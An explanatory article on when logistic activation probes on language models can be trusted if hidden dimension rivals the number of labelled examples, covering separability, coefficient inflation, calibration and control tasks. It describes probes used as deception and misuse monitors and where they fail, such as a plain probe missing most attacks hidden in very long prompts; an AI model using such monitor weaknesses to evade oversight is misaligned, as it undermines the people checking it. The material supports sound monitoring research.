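# Are activation probes trustworthy when hidden dimension rivals the number of examples?

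## What is an activation probe, and what can be trusted about it?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether some property holds, such as whether a user's request is harmful or the model is answering dishonestly. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model. Researchers first used probes to find out which information a network holds at which layer. Developers now also use them as monitors, because the model computes its activations anyway and a probe adds almost no computation.

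The usual probe is logistic regression, whose textbook guarantees assume many more examples than input variables. Activation probes often break that assumption, because a current model represents each piece of text with thousands of numbers, while there are often only hundreds of labelled examples of deception or misuse. Whether such a probe can be trusted depends on which of its results is used: its ranking of examples from most to least suspicious, its probability for each example, or the direction it learned in activation space.

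### From text to vector

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result, so the vector accumulates the results of all the layers so far (*ADAPT*, 2026). Its length, d, is fixed for a given model. For example, d is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026).

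To build a training set, a researcher runs the frozen model on n labelled texts and stores the residual stream at one layer. This gives one vector per token, but logistic regression needs one vector per text. One common solution is to keep only the last token's vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) does this for 113 classification datasets, so that the relevant information comes before the token being probed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses the last token because the model predicts the next token from that position. The other common solution is to average the vectors of all tokens. For a linear probe, scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the token scores.

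The choice between a last-token probe and an averaging probe can matter a good deal. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B to build a monitor for conversations that could lead to significant real-world harm. Their last-token probe did consistently poorly, while the averaging probe came close to their best design, an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token. They attribute this to the fact that the stakes of a conversation often depend on context spread throughout it.

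### The classifier and its scores

Write x for the activation vector and y for the label, 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The probe has one coefficient per dimension, collected in a vector w, and an intercept b:

z = w·x + b,  p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The raw score z is the logit, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88% and a logit of −2 gives 12%. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

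L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy loss. A harmful message contributes 0.11 to the sum if the probe scores it 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The second part is the ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. It equals λ/2 times the squared length of the coefficient vector. For a probe with two coefficients, 3 and 4, the squared length is 25, so a strength of λ = 0.01 adds 0.125 to the loss.

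Papers rarely state λ in this form. The popular software library scikit-learn takes an inverse strength C that multiplies a summed loss, so λ = 1/(nC), and the same C means a weaker penalty on a larger dataset. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses C = 1 for honesty probes with 341 to 490 training examples, so λ is between 0.002 and 0.003. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses C = 0.1 with roughly 68 examples in each training fold, so λ is about 0.15.

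Three measures describe how well a probe's scores work. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ten harmful and ten harmless messages form 100 pairs with one of each, and an AUC of 0.93 means the probe scores the harmful message higher in 93 of them. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the probe flags as positive. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the rate is 1%. Calibration means that among examples scored p, a fraction p are positive. If 50 messages score 0.8, 40 of them should be harmful.

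A probe can have a high AUC and still miss many cases when the false positive rate must be low. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.91 on conversations unlike the training data, but at a 1% false positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases.

### Ranking, probability and direction

Suppose a calibrated probe sorts 400 messages, half of them harmful, into four groups of 100, and someone then multiplies every logit by three.

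| Logit | Harmful messages in the group of 100 | Probability | Logit after tripling | Probability after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 0.12 | −6 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 27 | 0.27 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.998 |

The order of the groups and the AUC of 0.84 stay the same, but the probabilities become much less accurate. In the top group, the new score implies that about 1 in 400 messages is harmless, when the actual rate is 12 in 100. The average cross-entropy loss rises from 0.48 to 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 of a probe that always outputs 50%.

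The effect of tripling on an alarm depends on how its threshold is set. An alarm for the highest-scoring quarter of messages flags the same 100 as before. An alarm for any probability above 0.9 flagged nothing with the original scores, but after tripling it flags 200 messages, 39 of them harmless, a false positive rate of almost 20%. Similar inflation can occur in practice because fitting in high dimensions by itself tends to make coefficients too large.

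Tripling also leaves the direction of w unchanged, but the data may not determine that direction. If two activation coordinates always have the same value, each example gets the same logit from the coefficients (1, 0) as from (0, 1). The two coefficient vectors therefore produce identical rankings and probabilities, even though they are perpendicular. A researcher who finds the first vector cannot conclude from it that coordinate one encodes harmfulness. The same problem arises without duplicate coordinates when d exceeds n, because the training examples then have no component along some directions, and the data cannot determine the coefficients along them.

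### What probes are used for

Which of these properties a probe needs depends on its use. Researchers use probes diagnostically to find out what a model represents and where. The study of falsehood and impossibility fits a logistic probe at every depth of Gemma 3 4B, using 85 prompts, and compares it with classifiers that use only the statement's length or wording. If such a probe beats these controls on held-out prompts, the information is present in the activations, and this conclusion requires only good predictions. A claim that two concepts occupy different directions, as in the paper's title, also requires trustworthy coefficients.

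Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, trains a linear probe at each layer and uses the results to choose which layer to steer. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) ranged from 74% to 97% at the chosen layers. Choosing a layer this way only requires the probe to show where the classes separate well, whereas pushing activations along the probe's weight vector w requires that direction to be right.

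The newest use of probes is monitoring models in production. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) describes probes as having moved from analysis to deployment, and lists truthfulness, deception and misuse among their targets. The best documented case is at Google, where Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They trained their probes on 3,175 examples, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of an 8B Llama model.

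Kramár and colleagues' plain linear probe, averaged over tokens, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The design they selected, which adds a small neural network and attention over a sliding window, missed 3%. Production probes may therefore be more elaborate than logistic regression, but they also end in a logit, a sigmoid and a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack. This procedure requires a good ranking and a threshold that carries over to new data, but not calibrated probabilities.

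McKenzie and colleagues worked around their probes' probabilities more openly. In their proposed two-stage system, a language model gives a second opinion on the cases where the probe is least certain. They selected cases with scores near the median rather than 0.5 because their probes were imperfectly calibrated and mostly scored too low. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on different ones, and that mismatch may explain the miscalibration just as well as high dimension does.

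Some applications can't avoid this problem because they need the probability itself. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained logistic probes to estimate the chance that a model's answer to a question is correct. In one comparison, with 600 training examples per domain, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the subject and on whether the probe used activations from before or after the answer. A user who reads "80% likely to be correct" would want a much smaller gap.

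### Dimensions against examples

The ratio d/n, written κ, indicates how far a probe is from textbook conditions. It varies widely in practice. Khatri trained sentiment probes on 8,530 sentences from film reviews, while in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained monitors on as few as 10 synthetic conversations.

| Probe | Model | d | n | d/n |
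|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, Kale | Five open models | 128 after compression | 600 | 0.21 |
| Film-review sentiment, Khatri | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 8,530 | 0.48 |
| High-stakes monitor, McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | about 8,000 | 1.0 |
| 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | at most 1,024 | 3.5 or more |
| Three monitoring concepts, Checkervarty | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 10–590 | 9–538 |
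| Honesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim | Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 341–490 | 17–24 |
| Falsehood and impossibility | Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 85 | 30 |

In the first row, using all 4,096 dimensions of an 8B Llama model with 600 examples would give a ratio of 6.8 dimensions per example. But Kale first reduced the activations to their 128 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, so the regression had only 128 coefficients to fit.

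A probe can rank examples well even when d/n is high. When Checkervarty trained on 80 conversations, a d/n of 67, the AUC for two of three concepts was within a few hundredths of its value at 590 conversations. For the third concept, whether a reply follows the user's instruction, the AUC was up to 0.21 lower with the smaller set. Training also used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations to decide when to stop, so each probe relied on more than n labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim also judge their probes by AUC and by the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate. Multiplying every logit by three would change none of these figures, so "reliable" in their title refers to ranking.

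The hidden dimension d may also exaggerate the difficulty. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, estimated that the last-token activations of Llama 3 8B have at most a few dozen degrees of freedom on a given task, within 4,096 dimensions. That estimate can't simply replace d, because a surface with few degrees of freedom can still curve through many dimensions, and a linear probe needs a coefficient for each.

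Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n grow. Each estimated coefficient then converges to its true value, and the error in any logit goes to zero. In the proportional regime, d and n grow together with d/n fixed. A rough calculation shows why the logit error does not vanish in this regime. If the activation coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the classical formula gives every fitted coefficient an error variance of at least 4/n. The logit of a new example adds up d such errors, so its error variance is at least 4d/n, which stays constant as d and n grow together.

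An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten examples per variable. Following it doesn't make a probe safe, because a probe with exactly ten has d/n fixed at 0.1, which by definition puts it in the proportional regime. The error variance of the logit is then at least 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.63. An example whose true probability is 73% will typically be given a probability between 59% and 84%, whether the probe has 10 variables and 100 examples or 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 examples. These figures are optimistic, because the classical formula ignores the inflation of the coefficients. No probe in the table meets the rule. The high-stakes monitor would need about 82,000 labelled conversations, ten times what it had.

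## Why can a probe fit any labels when dimensions outnumber examples?

The estimate of logit error above assumed that training converges to a definite set of coefficients. When d rivals or exceeds n, it often doesn't, because the training data are separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the two classes without error. This can happen even if the labels were chosen by coin toss.

### Counting the labellings

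Three points in a plane that do not lie on one line can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways, and for each way some straight line has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. Four points have 16 labellings, and lines can separate 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that no line can separate are the labellings in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

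The information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. It holds for points in general position, which means that any d or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent. The number of labellings of n such points that a boundary through the origin can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

An intercept acts as one more dimension, so d + 1 replaces d for a probe with an intercept. For four points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

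Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first n points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings allow both labels. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step down to a single point gives the sum.

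Dividing by 2ⁿ, the number of all labellings, gives the chance that random labels are separable:

P(n, d) = [ (n−1 choose 0) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This is the chance of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If n is at most d, there are too few tosses to produce d heads, so the chance is 1. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one side comes up fewer than d times. That side is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the chance is one half.

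For a model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit 600 coin-flip labels perfectly every time, and 8,192 of them half the time. The chance of a perfect fit drops sharply around that point, from 98% with 8,000 examples to about 1% with 8,400.

A perfect fit of this kind also leaves the classification of new examples undetermined, as Cover (1964) pointed out in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. If one new text is added to the 600, the 601 points are still fewer than the dimensions, so some boundaries that fit all the training labels classify the new text as positive and others classify it as negative. This is true of real labels as well as random ones. With 8,192 randomly labelled examples that happen to be separable, Cover's formula still gives a 98% chance that a new example is ambiguous in this way. The probe's output on new text depends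 on which perfect boundary the training procedure picks.

Real activations may violate general position. No boundary can separate two texts that have identical activations and opposite labels, and if the vectors span only r dimensions, r replaces d. Compressing the activations has the same effect, so Kale's probes, with 128 principal components and 600 examples, would have practically no chance of fitting coin-flip labels.

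### Real signal makes separation easier

Cover's formula concerns labels that have nothing to do with the activations. If the labels do depend on the activations, separation becomes easier, because a boundary along the true direction already gets most examples right and the remaining dimensions only have to accommodate the exceptions. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how much easier. They assumed Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model with signal strength γ, the standard deviation of the true logit. In the proportional regime there is a sharp boundary. If d/n is above it, the data are separable with probability approaching 1, and if d/n is below it, with probability approaching 0. When both classes are equally common, the boundary is

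h(γ) = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

Z is a standard normal variable. V is the true logit divided by γ, with its sign reversed for negative examples, so V is positive when the logit's sign matches the label. Without signal, V is negative as often as positive, the best t is 0, and the expectation is 1/2, which is Cover's threshold. With signal, V is mostly positive, so a negative t makes tV − Z mostly negative and the expectation drops below 1/2.

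The table below lists the formula's values. The second column is the accuracy of a classifier that knows the true coefficients, which no probe can beat.

| Signal strength γ | Best possible accuracy | Separable if d/n exceeds | Examples needed to avoid separation at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.44 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 11,900 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.27 | 15,000 |
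| 5 | 89% | 0.19 | 22,000 |

Khatri's film-review probe has a d/n of 0.48 and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of fitting 8,530 coin-flip labels. But the boundary falls below 0.48 once γ exceeds roughly 0.5, which corresponds to a best possible accuracy of 60%. Sentiment is much easier to predict than that, so the theory implies that the real labels are separable. For Kale's compressed probes, with a d/n of 0.21, the labels would become separable only at a γ of about 4.2, or a best possible accuracy of about 88%.

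Unequal classes also lower the boundary, to d/n = 0.255 when 90% of examples are positive and there is no signal. Candès and Sur checked this value on simulated datasets of 4,000 examples. None was separable when d/n was below 0.24, and all were when it was above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar transition for elliptical distributions, a broader family than the Gaussian that includes heavy-tailed distributions, and for other models with two outcomes.

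### Why the loss has no minimum

Separable data are a problem for logistic regression without a penalty. Suppose w and b separate the training set, and let mᵢ be the logit of example i, with its sign reversed if the label is negative. Then every mᵢ is positive, and the loss is the average of ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)).

Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves the boundary in place but makes every signed logit ten times as large, so every term of the loss shrinks. For three examples with signed logits of 0.5, 1 and 2, the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.002. Multiplying by 10 again reduces it to about 10⁻²². However large the coefficients already are, doubling them lowers the loss further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite coefficients minimize it and the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist.

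A single misclassified example would stop this growth. At a signed logit of −0.5, it adds 0.97 to the summed loss, and multiplying the coefficients by 10 raises that to 5.0. If every possible boundary misclassifies at least one example, scaling up the coefficients eventually increases the loss, so the loss has a minimum at finite coefficients. A ridge penalty has the same effect on separable data.

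Software returns an answer all the same, and for gradient descent it is known where that answer is heading. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the coefficients are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a signed logit of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes. The reason is that each example pulls on the coefficients with a force of roughly e^(−mᵢ). As the logits grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate, and training goes on widening the gap around them.

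The probe's direction converges slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/ln t after t steps, while its length keeps growing. Running the solver on the same data from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 raises ln t by 6.9. For a new example half as far from the boundary as the closest training examples, the logit rises by about 3.5, enough to move its score from 73% to 99%.

The extra steps can improve the classification while worsening the probabilities. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, a deep network with the same kind of loss, for 4,000 passes through its data. After pass 50, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise monitoring the error and ignoring the loss, which makes sense only if nobody uses the probabilities. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for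 Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that with noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as examples, fully converged probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount, however large the dataset. If gradient descent stops at the right step, its probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. The right step depends on the unknown true coefficients, so in practice finding it requires validation data, as in Checkervarty's experiments.

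Many probes never get that far, because scikit-learn applies a ridge penalty with C = 1 by default. On separable data, that penalty largely determines the fitted probabilities, so a researcher who leaves the default in place has made this choice without examining it. With one positive example at x = 1, one negative example at x = −1 and no intercept, the fitted probability for the positive example is 84% at penalty strength λ = 0.1, 97% at λ = 0.01 and 99.5% at λ = 0.001.

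The choice of solver can also change the direction. In a two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, the most common optimizer in deep learning, for two million passes. It separated the data perfectly but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

### What training accuracy is worth

In practice, activations are often linearly separable. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of logistic probes for steering, tested six datasets at 28 layers each. It trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin, on standardized activations with almost no regularization. The classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset. The count per dataset ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, to all 28 for a set of sarcastic and ordinary headlines. The perceptron, an older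 and simpler algorithm, made no training errors in 144 combinations.

Gao and colleagues caution that the solver often produced convergence warnings, and they treat the result as a diagnostic signal, not proof. The warnings matter mainly for the 16 failures. A boundary with zero errors shows that the data are separable no matter how the solver found it, but a solver that stops early may miss a boundary that exists. The true count could therefore be higher than 152. A linear program, which Candès and Sur used in their simulations, can determine whether any given dataset is separable.

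A probe with thousands of dimensions and hundreds of examples should therefore reach perfect training accuracy whether or not the activations contain the concept. One can distinguish the two cases only by testing the probe on held-out examples. Cities, a set of statements about where cities are, was separable at 26 of 28 layers, and Common, a set of general claims, at 24. Yet with an untuned penalty equivalent to C = 1, accuracy on held-out statements at the best layer was about 99% or higher for Cities in all six models that Gao and colleagues tested, and between 65% and 70% for Common.

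Separability alone does not imply poor test accuracy. Suppose the averages of the two classes lie at distance μ on either side of the ideal boundary, and every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that scores new examples along the difference between the two training averages has expected accuracy Φ(μ² / √(μ² + d/n)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d = 4,096 dimensions and n = 600 examples, the accuracy is 99% for μ = 3, 64% for μ = 1 and 50% for μ = 0, although the training data are separable in all three cases. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) derives error bounds for the maximum-margin classifier on mixtures of this general kind. These bounds also apply to unpenalized logistic regression, since gradient descent converges to the same direction.

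Wu and colleagues describe a less favourable class of problems, with noisy labels, a few informative directions and somewhat more dimensions than examples. On these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, while gradient descent stopped early at a well-chosen point needs only polynomially many.

### Control tasks

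Held-out accuracy can also mislead if the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this in probes that predict grammatical properties such as part of speech. Such a probe might memorize that "walk" is usually a verb. To measure this, a researcher assigns each distinct word a random tag, labels every occurrence of the word with that tag in both the training and test sets, and trains the same kind of probe again. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones, so scores of 95% and 70% give a selectivity of 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

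A control task's labels must be random per word, not per example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. If each example gets its own random binary label, a probe with more dimensions than examples scores 100% on the training set and about 50% on the test set, and subtracting that 50% from the real test accuracy adds no information. The control is useful only if the random labels follow a pattern that a memorizing probe could carry over to the test set.

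Texts rarely recur, so probes for whole texts need some other pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control gives all states at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

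Selectivity is harder to interpret as a general score for probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control, so the ideal solution is simply to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its method prompts the language model to do the labelling. This reached 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

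Changing the data split is often a simpler way to test for a particular suspected shortcut. Gao and colleagues repeated their Cities experiment with all statements about a given city on the same side of the split. Held-out accuracy at the best layer stayed at 99% or higher, so the probes had not merely memorized cities. Neither method detects a shortcut that nobody thought of. For example, if harmful messages are longer than harmless ones in both the training and test sets, a probe that measures length will have high held-out accuracy and high selectivity.

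## Why are the fitted coefficients too large and too noisy?

When the training data are not separable, unpenalized logistic regression has one finite solution, and statistical software prints a coefficient, a standard error and a p-value for every dimension. According to classical theory, the coefficients are right on average and the standard errors give the typical size of their errors. Neither is true when d is a sizeable fraction of n, even with several examples per dimension.

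Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens instead. In the proportional regime, each fitted coefficient ŵⱼ behaves like

ŵⱼ ≈ α wⱼ + τ Zⱼ

where wⱼ is the true coefficient and Zⱼ is a standard normal variable. The inflation factor α is greater than 1, so the coefficients are too large on average, and τ is the noise around the inflated value. Both depend only on d/n and the signal strength γ. The theory assumes that labels follow a logistic model with equally common classes, and that the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. For standardized coordinates, which have variance 1, the true coefficients and τ are smaller by a factor of √n, while α is the same.

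Their main simulations used 4,000 examples, 800 dimensions and γ² = 5, so the true probability was between about 1% and 99% for 95% of examples. In one simulation, the true coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 4. The fitted coefficients, plotted against the true values, scattered around a line with a slope of 1.499, as the theory predicts, so a true coefficient of 10 typically came out near 15.

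The next table lists the theory's values for γ² = 5. Its last column is the angle θ between the learned and true directions, which follows from cos θ = αγ / √(α²γ² + κτ²).

| d/n | Examples per dimension | Inflation factor α | Coefficient noise τ | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very many | 1 | 2.66 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.17 | 3.35 | 22° |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.50 | 4.74 | 32° |
| Above about 0.32 | Fewer than about 3 | No finite fit | No finite fit | Not covered |

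The old rule of thumb of ten examples per dimension still leaves the coefficients 17% too large. Collecting more data doesn't help if d grows in proportion. With ten examples per dimension, Sur and Candès measured average slopes of 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168 for 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, which approach the theoretical 1.1678 rather than 1.

### Leaving one example out

To see where the inflation and the noise come from, compare a probe trained on all n examples with one trained on all except example i. Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *SLOE*, give a short derivation. At the minimum of the loss, the residuals yⱼ − pⱼ, each multiplied by its activation vector, sum to zero. This condition holds for both probes. Subtracting one version from the other, and using the fact that a single example hardly changes the logits of the rest, gives

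ŵ − ŵ₋ᵢ ≈ H⁻¹ xᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where ŵ₋ᵢ is the fit without example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the other examples' summed loss. Adding the example thus shifts the coefficients in a direction that moves its own score towards its own label. Its logit changes from the held-out value z₋ᵢ to

zᵢ ≈ z₋ᵢ + s (yᵢ − pᵢ),  s = xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ

The number s measures how strongly an example influences its own score. It is nearly the same for every example because it sums over many coordinates.

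With d fixed, s shrinks towards zero as n grows. With 4,000 examples and γ² = 5, s is about 0.02 for 10 dimensions, 0.96 for 400 and 3 for 800. A positive example with a held-out logit of −1 has a predicted probability of 27%. Including it in the training set leaves that probability at 27% with 10 dimensions, but raises it to 40% with 400 and to 57% with 800. With 800 dimensions, the probe now classifies the example correctly, although it has learned almost nothing that would help with other examples.

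In 10 dimensions, thousands of other examples constrain the coefficients along every direction, so one example barely moves them. With 800 dimensions, there are only five examples per dimension, so each example shifts the coefficients more, mostly along directions unrelated to the concept. These shifts add up to the noise τ.

Each training example's influence on its own score also explains the inflation. A longer coefficient vector lowers the loss on correctly classified examples and raises it on misclassified ones, and the best length balances the two. On the training set, that influence has removed some mistakes and made others milder, so the balance lies at a greater length than new data would justify. Yadlowsky and colleagues describe this as overfitting by amplifying the coefficients to produce extreme predictions. At the separability boundary, no mistakes remain to limit the length,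 and α goes to infinity. In linear regression, by contrast, Sur and Candès note that high-dimensional estimates stay unbiased and only their noise grows.

### The three equations

The values of α, τ and s come from a system of three equations. By symmetry, we only need to consider negative examples. Let Q₁ be the negative of an example's true logit, and let Q₂ be the example's held-out logit. Both are normal with mean zero, their variances are γ² and α²γ² + κτ² respectively, and their covariance is −αγ². The term κτ² is the variance contributed by the d coefficient errors, each multiplied by a coordinate with variance 1/n.

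The example's training logit is t = prox(Q₂), where the proximal operator is

prox(z) = the t that minimizes s ln(1 + eᵗ) + (t − z)²/2

The first term is the loss on a negative example and the second penalizes moving away from the held-out logit, so the operator finds a compromise between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = z − s σ(t), which is the leave-one-out formula for a label of 0. In this notation, the system is

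κ²τ² = s² E[ 2σ(Q₁) σ(t)² ]

0 = E[ 2σ(Q₁) Q₁ σ(t) ]

1 − κ = E[ 2σ(Q₁) / (1 + s σ(t)(1 − σ(t))) ]

The factor 2σ(Q₁) turns an average over all examples into an average over negative ones, because σ(Q₁) is the probability that the label is negative and half of all labels are negative.

The top equation determines the noise. A coordinate unrelated to the label still gets a non-zero coefficient, because by chance it correlates slightly with the residuals. A negative example's residual has size σ(t), so the variance τ² is the average squared residual multiplied by (s/κ)². In the classical limit with γ² = 5, the typical residual is 0.38 and s/κ is 7.1, which gives a τ of 2.66. At d/n = 0.2, the typical residual is smaller, 0.31, because fitting to each example moves its score towards its label. But s/κ more than doubles, to 15, so τ rises to 4.74.

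The middle equation determines the inflation α. At the minimum of the loss, the residuals are uncorrelated with every coordinate, and therefore with the true logit. If α were too small, the residuals would still be correlated with the true logit, and larger coefficients would reduce the loss.

If the held-out logit changes slightly, the training logit changes by only a fraction 1/(1 + s σ(t)(1 − σ(t))) of that amount, and the fit absorbs the rest. The last equation sets s so that the absorbed share averages d/n, which is 20% for a probe with 800 coefficients and 4,000 examples.

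Sur and Candès report that the system has a unique solution exactly when d/n and γ are on the non-separable side of the boundary. The individual true coefficients don't appear in the system, so a researcher can predict the average inflation without knowing which coordinates matter, although γ still has to be estimated from the data.

### Standard errors that are too small

Sur and Candès tested the noise prediction in a second simulation, again with d/n = 0.2 and γ² = 5. Half the true coefficients were close to 7 and the other half were zero. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, the fitted values of the zero coefficients had a standard deviation of about 4.75. Their theory predicts 4.74, while the classical formula predicts 2.66. The classical value is 1/√0.141, where 0.141 is the average of p(1 − p), a measure of how much information each label carries.

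The standard errors that software reports are somewhat closer to the truth, because software evaluates the formula with the fitted coefficients, which exaggerate the logits and so imply less information per label. They are still too small: for a typical coefficient whose true value is zero, none of the 10,000 standard errors from the statistics package R reached 4.5.

This much noise makes individual coefficients hard to interpret. A true coefficient of 7 has an average fitted value of 10.5, but 5% of the coefficients whose true value is 0 are fitted below −9.3 or above 9.3. A fitted value of 8 could come from a true value of 7 or 0. Dividing every coefficient by α would correct the average but leave noise of 3.16, still more than the classical formula gives.

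Activation coordinates are also correlated, which makes individual coefficients noisier. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extends the theory to Gaussian coordinates with any covariance. The inflation factor stays the same, because a logistic fit depends only on the logits, and one can transform correlated coordinates into independent ones without changing any logit. But the noise in a coefficient equals τ divided by the standard deviation that remains in its coordinate once all the others are known. If the others predict 98% of a coordinate's variance, its coefficient is seven times as noisy as that of an independent coordinate with the same variance.

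The same problem makes confidence intervals for a probe's outputs unreliable. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues with 4,000 examples, standard 90% intervals for the predicted probabilities began to miss the true probabilities too often once d/n exceeded 0.05. A probe on a model with 4,096 dimensions would need about 82,000 labelled examples to stay below that ratio.

Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap, which refits the model on examples drawn with replacement, also produces invalid confidence intervals in the proportional regime. One reason is that each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. At γ² = 5 and d/n = 0.2, this raises the ratio of dimensions to distinct examples to 0.32, about where the data become separable.

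### Why the p-values fail

A coordinate's p-value is supposed to measure how surprising its coefficient would be if the coordinate were irrelevant. Among irrelevant coordinates, 5% should have a p-value below 5%. The likelihood-ratio test computes the p-value by retraining the probe without the coordinate and comparing the two summed losses. By Wilks' classical theorem, if the coordinate is irrelevant, twice the difference in losses follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases.

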